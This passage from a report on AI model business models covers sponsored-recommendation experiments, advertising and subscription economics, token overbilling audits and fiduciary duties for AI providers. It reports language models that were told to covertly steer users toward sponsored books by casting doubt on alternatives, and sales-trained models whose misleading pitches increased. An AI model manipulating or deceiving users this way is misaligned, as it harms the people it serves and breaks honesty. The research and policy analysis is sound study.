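| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

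Moving from search to chat did little by itself to change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the model was told to persuade people, and all five models were about equally persuasive.

The accuracy score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. In the group facing open persuasion, only 22% noticed any bias. Those who did were right about 80% of the books they named, so the main difficulty was suspecting the assistant at all.

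The models rarely invented facts about the books. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than an unsponsored one, and were far more likely to raise doubts or warnings about unsponsored books. People chose a sponsored book more often in conversations with more of these doubts. The models determined when doubts appeared, so this doesn't prove that the doubts changed people's minds. Still, the findings suggest that checking an assistant's praise for false claims would miss much of the persuasion.

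The labels' effect is uncertain. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but the margin of error ranges from a fall of about 12 points to a slight rise. The comparison is also less reliable because the researchers tested the labelled version in a separate study two weeks later. Even with labels, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book.

Steering did little measurable harm here. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant difference between groups. Most people were apparently as happy with a book the assistant had pushed as others were with one they had found themselves. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

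But the sponsored books were chosen at random from relevant titles, and participants paid nothing for them. With real sponsors, the company willing to pay most for a customer may be the one that makes the most profit from each sale, which can mean a worse deal for the buyer. Neither this experiment nor the flight tests measured whether people would buy a product the assistant recommended if it cost them twice as much.

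### Training a model to win sales

Unlike the models in the book experiment, which had instructions to persuade, the two small models that El and Zou trained, Qwen and Llama, had to learn to persuade from simulated customers' choices. In the sales task, the models wrote pitches for electronics from Amazon. The first method trained them only on the winning pitches, and the second also trained them to predict what the customers had thought of each pitch.

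| Model and method | Share of contests won against the untrained version | Pitches that misrepresented the product, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% to 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and customers' thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% to 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and customers' thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. In the detailed results, the two figures come from different methods used with Llama, the sales figure from the first and the deception figure from the second. The 14% rise is relative and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

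Deception rose in all four cases, but it doesn't seem to have caused the higher sales. Qwen's misleading pitches increased most under the first method, which gained it almost no sales, while Llama's sales rose far more with a much smaller increase in misleading pitches. Real people also preferred Llama's trained pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. A provider that trains its assistant on sales could therefore make it less honest and earn nothing from the dishonesty. The provider would have little commercial reason to keep the lies, but it would have to look for them in order to remove them.

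### When adverts pay for a better service

Advertising can also make an assistant available to people who would otherwise have none. *Monetizing Intelligence* sets out a model of this trade-off for a single provider with no competitors. Users differ in how much they value quality, which the model represents by a number θ between 0 and 1. For each plan, the provider chooses a quality q, an amount of advertising a (also between 0 and 1) and a price. A user's benefit is

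θq(1 − δa) − price

where δ is the share of quality that full advertising destroys. A sponsored recommendation may fit the user less well, for example, or users may hold back personal details that the assistant needs. The provider's advertising income from each user is

λqa + r(a − a²/2)

The first term is the extra income from good service. For example, an assistant that works out that someone needs a waterproof jacket for cycling can show an advert they are more likely to click. The larger λ is, the more this matters. The second term is what the provider earns from showing adverts at all, with each extra advert worth less than the one before. In the basic version, quality costs the provider q²/2 per user.

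For one of its charts, the paper uses δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.15. With those values, its formulas give the following results for four users.

| How much the user values quality (θ) | Subscriptions only: quality | Subscriptions only: price | With adverts: quality supplied | With adverts: quality left after adverts | With adverts: price | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Better off |
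| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.05 | Better off |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | Worse off |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Worse off |

With subscriptions alone, the bottom half of users get nothing useful, because a good cheap plan would draw people away from the expensive one. Advertising income makes it worthwhile to serve about half of those users. The user at 0.60 gets a more capable assistant, but the adverts make the service worse overall than before. That user is still better off because the price falls by more than half.

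The user at 0.75 gets lower quality than they would without adverts, because the damage adverts do makes good service less profitable. The user at 0.90 never sees an advert and gets the same service as they would without them, but pays about 7% more. The cheaper plans are now worse, so the provider can charge more to people who want to avoid them.

The gains at the bottom depend on λ. If better service added nothing to the value of an advert, the bottom half would again get no useful service. The paper notes that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all use the content of conversations to match adverts, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove better service raises advertising income. Better service could even lower it. An answer that names the best jacket and where to buy it leaves the user with less reason to click on an advert, so the provider would have a reason to make its shopping advice a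 little worse.

Limits on advertising can help users or hurt them. In one example, with δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and r = 0.18, users' total benefit is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a complete ban, and 0.049 if the provider may show up to 78% of the maximum amount of advertising. But with the values in the table, even a slight limit would leave users worse off overall, because some of those at the bottom would lose their service.

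The model assumes that users know how much quality they lose to adverts and choose their plans accordingly. But most people in the book experiment didn't notice that the assistant was steering them. Users who can't see a loss won't pay to avoid it, so a provider that let sponsors influence its answers would lose fewer subscriptions than the model predicts, and would have a stronger incentive to allow that influence.

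### What assistants do when nobody asks them to sell

Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, argues that general assistants tend to side with buyers. Tannenbaum searched 279 first replies that GPT models gave between 2023 and 2025 to people who seemed to want a purchase recommendation. About 23% contained recommending phrases such as "best option", and 39% contained cautious ones such as "it depends". None contained a phrase that moves a sale along, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". Such phrases were also rare in more recent answers from GPT-5.4, unless the user asked about buying or booking.

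This is weak evidence. The author's company has links to Javo, an AI sales agent, so it stands to gain if people believe that ordinary assistants sell badly. The older conversations took place before ChatGPT carried adverts. The main weakness is that a search for sales phrases would miss an assistant that favours a seller without asking anyone to buy. The models that Salvi and colleagues studied did this by casting doubt on the alternatives.

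In a small experiment in the same paper, telling a small OpenAI model to act as a sales representative was enough to change its behaviour. It suggested a next step towards buying in all five invented shopping problems, compared with two when it acted as a general assistant. In both roles, it made a clear, correct choice of product in three of the five.

The book experiment offers better support for Tannenbaum's view. When sponsored books came first in the chat but the model had no instruction to promote them, it described them in almost the same way as the others, and people chose them only slightly more often than chance. The persuasive models had the same catalogue and differed only in being told to promote the sponsored books.

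## Subscriptions and usage charges for AI models

Users who pay the provider directly avoid some of the conflicts of advertising and commissions. They usually pay a flat monthly fee or a charge that rises with use. Both give the provider a financial interest in how much people use the assistant, but not a share of what they lose.

Suppose three people use the same assistant. The provider either charges each of them $20 a month or bills each of them one and a half times what it spends on their computing.

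| User | Computing cost | Profit from the flat fee | Profit from metered billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opens the app | $0 | $20 | $0 |
| Uses it a few times a week | $8 | $12 | $4 |
| Runs it all day | $60 | −$40 | $30 |

A provider that charges a flat fee earns the most from subscribers who never use the service. If it charges by usage instead, its most profitable customers are those who use the most computing, whether or not they needed it.

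### People who pay and stay away

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Two of the clubs charged a flat fee of up to $85 a month, or $100 for a ten-visit pass. Members who paid more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them over $17 when they could have paid $10. Four in five would have saved money by paying per visit. The average member in this group paid about $1,400 in total and could have saved about $600.

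These savings figures cover only people who paid the full monthly price themselves, about one in nine of those in the study. For many of the others, an employer paid part of the fee.

Gym members expected to go 9.5 times a month but went 4.17 times. At 9.5 visits, an $80 monthly membership costs $8.42 a visit, so joining made sense given what they expected. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and cancellation, which would cost someone paying $80 a month about $185. The monthly contract renewed automatically, while the annual one expired unless the member signed up again. Monthly members paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year.

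Some people may buy a gym membership to push themselves to exercise, so a high price per visit isn't necessarily a mistake. But that wouldn't explain why members overestimated their visits or took months to cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation, though they accept that persuasive staff could account for most of the findings.

AI subscribers may misjudge their use less badly than gym members do, because opening a chatbot takes much less effort than going to a gym. But automatic renewal works the same way for both. An AI provider has a record of each subscriber's use, so its assistant could tell someone who sends ten messages a month that each one costs them $2. If that person then cancelled, the provider would lose $20 a month.

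### Anthropic's weekly limits

Heavy users are the opposite problem for a provider that charges a flat fee. In July 2025 Anthropic told Claude's paying subscribers that from 28 August it would add weekly limits to the existing ones, which reset every five hours. The company said the change would affect fewer than 5% of users, according to the email that tankenmate (2025) posted online under the title *Anthropic introduces new weekly limits for paid subs*. It blamed account sharing, the resale of access, and people "running Claude 24/7 in the background", all of which it said strained capacity for everyone.

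Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that one user had "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". Even $20,000 would equal the monthly fees of 100 such subscribers. If Anthropic measured the usage at its list prices, its own computing costs were lower, but probably still far more than $200.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits devs call foul* reports that Anthropic didn't specify the exact limits but said most Max 20x subscribers could expect 240–480 hours of Sonnet 4 and 24–40 hours of Opus 4 a week. A week has 168 hours, so subscribers could reach the Sonnet limit only by running more than one session at once. The Opus limit could affect someone who used that model throughout an ordinary working week. Anthropic said it would support long-running uses through other options in future.

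British bookmakers had restricted a similar share of their customers, 4.31% of active accounts. Bookmakers and AI providers both cap the few customers who cost them far more than they pay, and most others never notice. Both also cite abuse, which is a fair reason for some of the caps but not all, because someone who runs Claude all night on their own account is using it heavily but isn't cheating.

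The comparison fails in other ways. A bookmaker sets a stake factor for each customer based on how skilled it thinks they are, while Anthropic announced limits for whole plans a month ahead. Heavy users also take up computers that Anthropic pays for and other subscribers could be using. Most importantly, a bookmaker gains when a customer chooses badly, but Anthropic gains nothing when Claude gives a subscriber a wrong answer. If the subscriber has to ask again, Anthropic pays for more computing.

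A flat fee gives a provider a reason to skimp, because it can save money by giving shorter answers, reasoning less or using a cheaper model. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, adjusts how deeply it reasons about each request. Reasoning less is sensible for easy questions and saves users time, but a subscriber can't easily tell when a provider has cut too much.

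### What a token is and why users can't check the count

Developers who build products on a model usually pay by the token. A token is a piece of text that the model handles as one unit, such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. If output costs $10 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs half a cent.

The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could claim that the model used four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

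Users can count a text's tokens with software, but a model sometimes splits words in unusual ways, so a count that differs from the provider's doesn't prove that the provider lied. A provider could also publish counting software that doesn't match what its model uses.

In simplified form, the provider's profit on an answer is

price × tokens reported − cost × tokens generated − cost of any manipulation

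Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $6 to generate them. If it bills honestly, it makes a profit of $4 per million tokens. If it reports 11.2% more tokens than it generated, its profit rises 28% to $5.12, before subtracting the cost of the manipulation.

The 11.2% comes from an experiment based on the assumption that the provider let users see how likely the model was to produce each token. Many services let a model choose only from a shortlist of likely tokens, such as the smallest group with a combined probability of 99%. A user who could see the shortlist could challenge any token that wasn't on it.

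This makes cheating harder. Finding the longest believable way to split an answer is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But a provider doesn't need the longest split to make money. The researchers wrote a simple program that broke some of the longer tokens into shorter ones and reported the new version only if every piece could have come from the shortlist. In tests on answers to 600 prompts, the program could raise the bill for one small Llama model by up to 11.2% with a 99% shortlist, 1.8% with a 95% shortlist and 0.28% with a 90% shortlist.

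The overcharge is therefore small when the shortlist has few options, and the method worked only at settings that make a model's word choices unusually random. A provider that keeps the probabilities secret has no such limit and could report "Damascus" as eight tokens, one for each letter.

Overcounting is easier to detect across many answers. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing each reported count with an estimate of the average number of tokens the model would use for the same text. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and raises or lowers it by a percentage after each answer. If every count is five tokens too high and the auditor adds 1% for each extra token, the score grows by 5% per answer and passes 20 after 62 answers. If the estimates are accurate, an honest provider has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching that score.

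### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging for characters instead of tokens, which would remove the incentive to overcount. "Damascus" has eight characters no matter how the provider splits it into tokens, and anyone can count them.

They also prove that no other kind of price works, as long as the bill adds up a price for each token. If two ways of splitting a text cost different amounts, the provider has a reason to report the more expensive one, so every split must cost the same. One possible split is into single characters, so the price of a token must equal the combined price of its characters. The provider could charge different prices for different characters, but the simplest version charges the same for all.

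A provider could switch from charging per token to charging per character without changing its average profit margin by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. For example, a price of $10 per million tokens would become $2.50 per million characters if the text averaged one token for every four characters.

The profit on individual answers would vary more, because computing costs still depend on the number of tokens. For the small Llama model, between 92% and 94% of answers remained profitable. The answers that lost money had few characters per token, as answers in languages other than English often do. A provider might charge more in those languages or improve how its model splits their text into tokens. Better splitting would raise profit under the new price, because fewer tokens would mean lower costs for the same income.

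Charging by the character wouldn't stop a provider from making its model wordier, and it wouldn't help much when the user can't see the text.

### Paying for hidden reasoning

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI charges for this reasoning as output tokens, although developers can't see it, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, users of its Claude 4 models see a summary but pay for the full reasoning, so the number of tokens billed doesn't match the text they receive. Providers have legitimate grounds for hiding the full reasoning, since competitors could use it to train similar models.

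Hidden reasoning tokens can make up most of the bill. *CoIn* (2025), a proposal for auditing them, reports that they often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Discrepancy in Token Counts*, a user who had asked a model to say hello counted four tokens in the reply, "Hello, world!". OpenAI's usage report showed 214, of which 192 were reasoning, leaving 18 unexplained. A reply in another thread, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, says that the total can include other tokens that users don't see. The gap is probably due to such tokens rather than overcharging, but the user had no way to confirm this.

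A provider that charges for hidden reasoning tokens could overcharge users by inventing tokens or by making the model do unnecessary reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) therefore argues that an audit should check both the number of hidden tokens and whether they contribute to the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes estimating a plausible count from the question and answer. However, *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that audits that rely on the provider's own evidence can't guarantee an honest count, and concluded that users need outside verification.

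A provider can profit from unnecessary reasoning even when it counts tokens accurately. In an example from *Test-Time Compute Games*, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, and a provider charges 25% more than its costs.

| Amount of reasoning | Accuracy | Price | User's benefit after paying | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 |
| High | 90% | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |

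The extra reasoning costs the provider 75 cents and is worth only 40 cents to the user, but it quadruples the provider's profit. The user doesn't leave, because the only rival offers a benefit of 38 cents at best. In experiments with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, this kind of market could be up to 19% inefficient. The researchers suggest an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality for each task, and the winner's payment depends on how much more value it offers than the next-best bidder. Providers would then profit from extra reasoning only if it was worth more than it cost, though someone would have to check their claims about quality.

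Providers also give customers ways to spend less. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a setting for how much effort Claude puts into reasoning, and suggests instructions that make it reason less often. A company that wanted only to sell as many tokens as possible would have little reason to publish this advice. The advice helps developers who read the documentation and test several settings, but someone who keeps the default may never learn how much reasoning they needed.

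### What researchers have found on real bills

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* shows that a provider could misreport tokens, but gives no example of one that has. Misreporting would breach the provider's contracts and could ruin its reputation. The researchers reply that carmakers took similar risks when they falsified emissions data, and that many small AI providers have less reputation to lose.

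The best evidence of overcharging concerns gateways, companies that resell access to other companies' models. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Eight charged exactly what their published prices and reported token counts implied. The other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% too much. The second billed $11.09 for tests that should have cost $6.81. OpenAI's own bill was correct by the same measure.

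A bill can be correct for the reported number of tokens even if that number is wrong. One of the eight gateways reported about 365,000 output tokens for the tests, compared with 201,000 when the researchers used OpenAI directly. The gateway may have inflated the count, served a different model or produced longer answers, and the billing comparison can't show which.

Lin and colleagues also found signs that some gateways swap in other models. They trained software to recognise each model from its answers. The software identified 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5, but only 13% of those from one gateway that claimed to sell the same model. A gateway that charges the GPT-5 price for a cheaper model profits much as one that invents tokens does.

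Evidence that services deliberately lengthen their answers is weaker. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 third-party services the same questions twice, the second time with a prompt that normally produces a longer answer. The prompt should make little difference if a service is already stretching its answers, and it made little difference for seven of the 15.

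In trials with four open models, the test had wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest services on average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain seven failures. But all seven services that failed offered newer models, which might respond differently to the prompt even without tampering. All four services that offered the older GPT-4o-mini passed. Results for the same newer models from OpenAI itself would help to settle this. Chen and colleagues say their results are not conclusive evidence of deliberate manipulation by any provider.

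### Why competition may not help

Competition can make overcounting more tempting. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens. A rival charges $8 for the same model but reports 25% more tokens than it generates. Both collect $10 for every million tokens they generate, but the rival's advertised price is 20% lower, so it wins customers who compare only advertised prices.

An honest provider may not expose its rival. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why companies often keep quiet about each other's hidden charges. In its example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Hilton advertises it for $80 and makes up the $20 difference on extras, such as parking and phone calls, that guests don't think about when they book. A fictional rival, Transparent, charges $100 and gives the extras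 away.

If Transparent warns Hilton's guests about the extras, they learn to avoid them, perhaps by bringing a mobile phone. If they count that inconvenience as a $10 cost, a night at Hilton costs them $90 in all, which is still less than the $100 they would pay at Transparent. The warning loses Hilton money without winning Transparent any customers, so neither company has a reason to give it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". They cite a report that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

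The same thing could happen with AI subscriptions that charge for extra use. Suppose one provider charges $20 for a plan that costs $25 to supply. It makes up the loss because most subscribers end up buying extra use they didn't expect to need, which is priced at $8 and costs only $3 to supply. A rival charges $25 for the plan and $3 for the same extra use, so a typical subscriber pays $28 with either company. If the rival explains the first provider's pricing, subscribers can keep the $20 plan, stop at its limit and use a free chatbot for the rest. If they would rather accept that inconvenience than pay $8, they have no reason to switch.

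Customers can't avoid false token counts the way they can avoid using a hotel's phone. A customer who knew that a provider was overcounting by 25% would therefore have good reason to leave, and an honest rival would gain from exposing it. But the rival would need proof, and the evidence is on the other company's computers. A dishonest provider can also advertise honest counts, and customers who see only the text and the bill can't tell which company to believe.

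## Legal duties of loyalty for AI providers

Clients often can't judge the work of their lawyers or trustees, much as AI users can't check how a provider produced an answer or a bill. The law therefore treats lawyers and trustees as fiduciaries, who must act in the client's interest. Fiduciaries owe a duty of care, which concerns competence, and a separate duty of loyalty, which concerns whose interests they serve. Missing a filing deadline breaches a lawyer's duty of care, however good the lawyer's intentions. A lawyer who urges a client to settle because the other side has promised the lawyer work breaches the duty of loyalty, even if the settlement is fair.

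In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that people trust online services with sensitive information, as they trust doctors, so the services should have a duty not to use it against them, even without a contract that says so. American companies can challenge privacy rules as unconstitutional limits on free speech. Balkin hoped to avoid this problem by treating the companies as fiduciaries, like lawyers, who generally have no free-speech right to reveal their clients' secrets. The duties would vary with the service and how much it encourages users to depend on it, so Google would owe its users less than a psychotherapist owes patients.

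Balkin's version of the duty would cover some of the conduct that former DraftKings employees described. A sportsbook uses customers' information against them when it searches their records for people who will lose more if they are given a bonus. The duty would be harder to apply to an assistant that gives every customer the same bad tip, because giving that tip requires no personal information.

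### How a conflict becomes a breach

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, by Benjamin Lange, extends the duty of loyalty from users' data to the developer's control of the whole assistant. The developer decides how to train the assistant, what it remembers and when it intervenes. Users can't inspect those decisions, and they rely on the assistant more as they share more with it. Lange accepts that this isn't enough to make the developer a fiduciary, since employers also have power over people who depend on them without being their fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act for the user.

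Lange argues that the design of an assistant can amount to an undertaking to act in the user's interests. An assistant that seems attentive and concerned for a user's interests invites the user to rely on it, and fiduciary law can hold the company to that undertaking even if its contract disclaims it. On this view, a broker couldn't avoid the duty just by stating in its terms that nothing its assistant produces is advice.

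A company that profits from engagement and controls an AI assistant's behaviour has a conflict of interest whenever the most engaging answer differs from the best one for the user. Lange considers this a breach of loyalty even if it harms nobody. A trustee who puts a client's money into a venture she profits from is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the client was entitled to a decision uninfluenced by the trustee's own interest.

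Correcting the assistant's answers doesn't remove the provider's conflict of interest. A companion app that stopped its chatbot from pleading with users who say goodbye would still make money from the time users spend in the app.

Users' approval doesn't settle the matter either, because long use may change what they want. Someone who talks for months to an assistant that always agrees may come to prefer agreement, which is easier to supply than good advice, and could then praise the assistant sincerely. Lange doesn't estimate how often this happens.

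The argument is less clear about how much self-interest a duty of loyalty allows. Lange writes that a conflict of interest is a breach in itself, but also that a company may have commercial interests as long as it doesn't put them above the user's. If the first statement is taken strictly, almost any company that hopes its subscribers will renew is in breach. The second is more workable, though applying it requires evidence of how the company made its decisions.

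Lange's remedies could supply some of that evidence. A company must eliminate a conflict if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, by keeping it from influencing decisions, or stop the activity. To neutralise a conflict, a company would:

- separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's behaviour
- have independent reviewers check its training and testing against users' interests
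- record the reasons for decisions that affect users
- make identifiable people answerable for those decisions

Lange admits that this is harder for AI companies than for financial advisers, whose commission is at least distinct from their advice. An AI company may train its model to maximise engagement. Moving the designers to another team achieves little if they still train the model that way.

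*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) bases the duty of loyalty on chatbots' human-like manner and focuses on what users would see. An assistant with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it, avoid it or decline to answer. If payday lenders had funded the platform, the assistant would say so when someone asked about small-business loans. Grok could warn people who asked about Elon Musk that its ownership makes a neutral answer unlikely. The assistant would also ask about privacy preferences at the start of a conversation. The company could still pursue engagement, but only when this didn't conflict with the user's interests.

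Erickson's proposals are much easier to adopt than Lange's, but a company could adopt them without changing much. It could add a sentence about its sponsor without reducing the sponsor's influence.

### Whether a bookmaker can be loyal to a bettor

A bookmaker is the hardest case for a duty of loyalty. Suppose a customer asks the bookmaker's AI assistant about a $10 bet with an even chance of winning. The bookmaker would pay out $19.09, a rival would pay $19.50, and the customer would be just as happy watching the game without a bet. Loyal advice would be to skip the bet or, if the customer insisted on betting, to use the rival, where the average loss is 25 cents instead of 45. If the customer followed either recommendation, the bookmaker would lose all the profit it expected from the bet.

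The three levels of remedy apply easily to bookmakers, which Lange doesn't discuss. A bookmaker can eliminate the conflict only if it stops taking the other side of bets. It could try to neutralise the conflict by giving the assistant to a separate team whose pay doesn't depend on customers' losses. However, the company would still decide whether to keep funding a product that sends its customers away, and the better the team did its job, the more reason the company would have to close the product. The remaining option is to stop giving advice.

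The rule against self-dealing applies only if the client hasn't consented, so a provider might avoid it by obtaining consent. Most people who bet with a bookmaker presumably know that it profits when they lose. But agreeing to bet against a bookmaker doesn't mean agreeing to be advised by it, and few customers could tell how far the advice was slanted. A bookmaker could still provide facts that a regulator can check, such as the average loss on each bet. Any recommendations should come from a company with no stake in the result.

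Some other counterparties could advise customers more safely. A CFD broker could pass on every trade its assistant suggests, so it no longer gained from the customer's losses on those trades. An exchange could bar its trading affiliate from taking the other side of trades its assistant suggests. Both would still have a reason to encourage frequent trading, but that is a smaller conflict.

Accounting offers a precedent for separating services that create a conflict of interest. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes how accounting firms audited companies that also bought lucrative consulting from them. An unfavourable audit could have put the consulting work at risk, so regulators got firms to separate the two services.

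Separation costs money because somebody has to pay the independent adviser. If better advice would cut a customer's losses from $80 a month to $30, a $77 subscription like MonsterGPT's would cost more than the $50 it saves. A general assistant that gives equally good advice for $20 a month would leave the same customer $30 better off.

### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

Companies tend to prefer disclosure to separation because it lets them keep earning money the same way. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse.

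Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiments. In the first, 147 students played advisers or estimators. Advisers closely examined jars of coins and suggested each jar's value to estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. The six jars were worth $18.16 on average. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers were also paid for their estimator's accuracy, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high.

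| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

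After the disclosure, estimators' guesses were about $2.50 further from the advice they received, but the advice had risen by $4. Estimators earned less, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The task was also flawed because most people underestimated the jars' value when they had no reason to exaggerate, so inflated advice could bring a guess closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off.

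A second experiment, with 261 people, used Pittsburgh houses that had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested roughly $204,000. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested $236,000 when the estimator didn't know about the conflict and $255,000 when the estimator did. As in the first experiment, estimators earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict.

Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the scepticism they expect, or feel free to mislead someone who has been warned. A follow-up strongly supported the second explanation, since people judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. Support for the first was more mixed, because some advisers toned down their advice to stay believable.

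Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which advisers earned a reward if people chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers recommended the worse lottery without disclosing their reward, 52% of people followed the advice. When advisers disclosed it, people trusted them less but 81% complied, partly because the adviser would have lost the reward if they refused. In a later test, 84% complied when the adviser disclosed the reward and 52% when a third party did.

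Later evidence is mixed. In a direct replication of the house experiment, Sah again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but found little or no effect on people's estimates. In the pooled data from both studies, people who received a disclosure ended up financially worse off. In work on professional norms, Sah found that disclosure can reduce bias where advisers expect to put clients first. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* reports another experiment, which found no overall effect.

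Some experiments have found that disclosure works when people get feedback or can punish bad advisers. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) objects that those experiments made lies unrealistically easy to identify. The most encouraging result is from research by Sah and Loewenstein, reported in Medical Xpress' *Nothing to declare* (2014), in which disclosure led advisers to avoid conflicts of interest when they could. A travel site that had to publish its commissions might drop the most embarrassing ones.

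An AI model could exaggerate in the same way without feeling anything about the warning. If a warning label reduces sales and the developer trains the model on sales, training will favour replies that recover the lost sales.

The best evidence so far on disclosure by chatbots comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 when people saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 when they saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, which nearly everyone knew anyway. Support rose by only 6.3 points when they also saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to conceal its goal.

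In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels and a warning had no significant effect. After a full explanation of the experiment, participants who had seen them were just as likely to give up their book as the others in the persuasion groups, so they evidently hadn't learned everything that mattered from the labels. Unlike the campaign's card, which showed how the chatbot would try to persuade people, a label only identifies the product a company wants to sell.

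Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave everyone an identical chatbot, so it couldn't exaggerate in response to the card as Cain's advisers did, but a company could train its chatbot to exaggerate. Sah's results also suggest that a warning should come from the app or a regulator, and not from the chatbot, as Erickson proposes. People may feel less pressure to please a chatbot than a person, although many were polite to the companion that tried to stop them leaving.

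### Comparing four remedies

Suppose a bookmaker advises a customer, and better advice would cut the customer's monthly losses from $80 to $30. The table compares the effects four remedies would have.

| Remedy | What changes | What good advice costs the bookmaker each month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The bookmaker tells customers that it profits from their losses | $50 | Customers may discount the advice too little |
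| Duty of loyalty | The bookmaker faces a penalty for slanting the advice | $50 | Somebody has to detect the breach |
| Separation | Another company supplies the assistant | $50, but the bookmaker doesn't control the advice | Independent advice needs another source of money |
| Different pay | The company charges a fee and no longer takes the other side of bets | Nothing, if the customer bets as much as before | Fees reward frequent betting |

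To make slanted advice unprofitable, the expected penalty for breaching a duty of loyalty must exceed the $50 a month the provider gains from it. If a regulator catches one breach in 100, the penalty must exceed $5,000 for each month of slanted advice. If independent reviews and written records raise the chance of detection to one in four, anything above $200 is enough. Lange's measures could therefore make the duty enforceable with much smaller penalties.

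For bookmakers, the best remedy is to separate the assistant from the bookmaker, as long as the separation covers payments as well as ownership. An independent assistant that earned a commission on the losses of customers it referred would have the same conflict. Changing how the provider earns money works well where customers will accept the new price. A duty of loyalty is more useful for general assistants, because they answer too many kinds of question for a regulator to remove every conflict in advance. Disclosure can support any of these remedies, but it is too unreliable to use alone.

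### Shareholders, users' interests and paternalism

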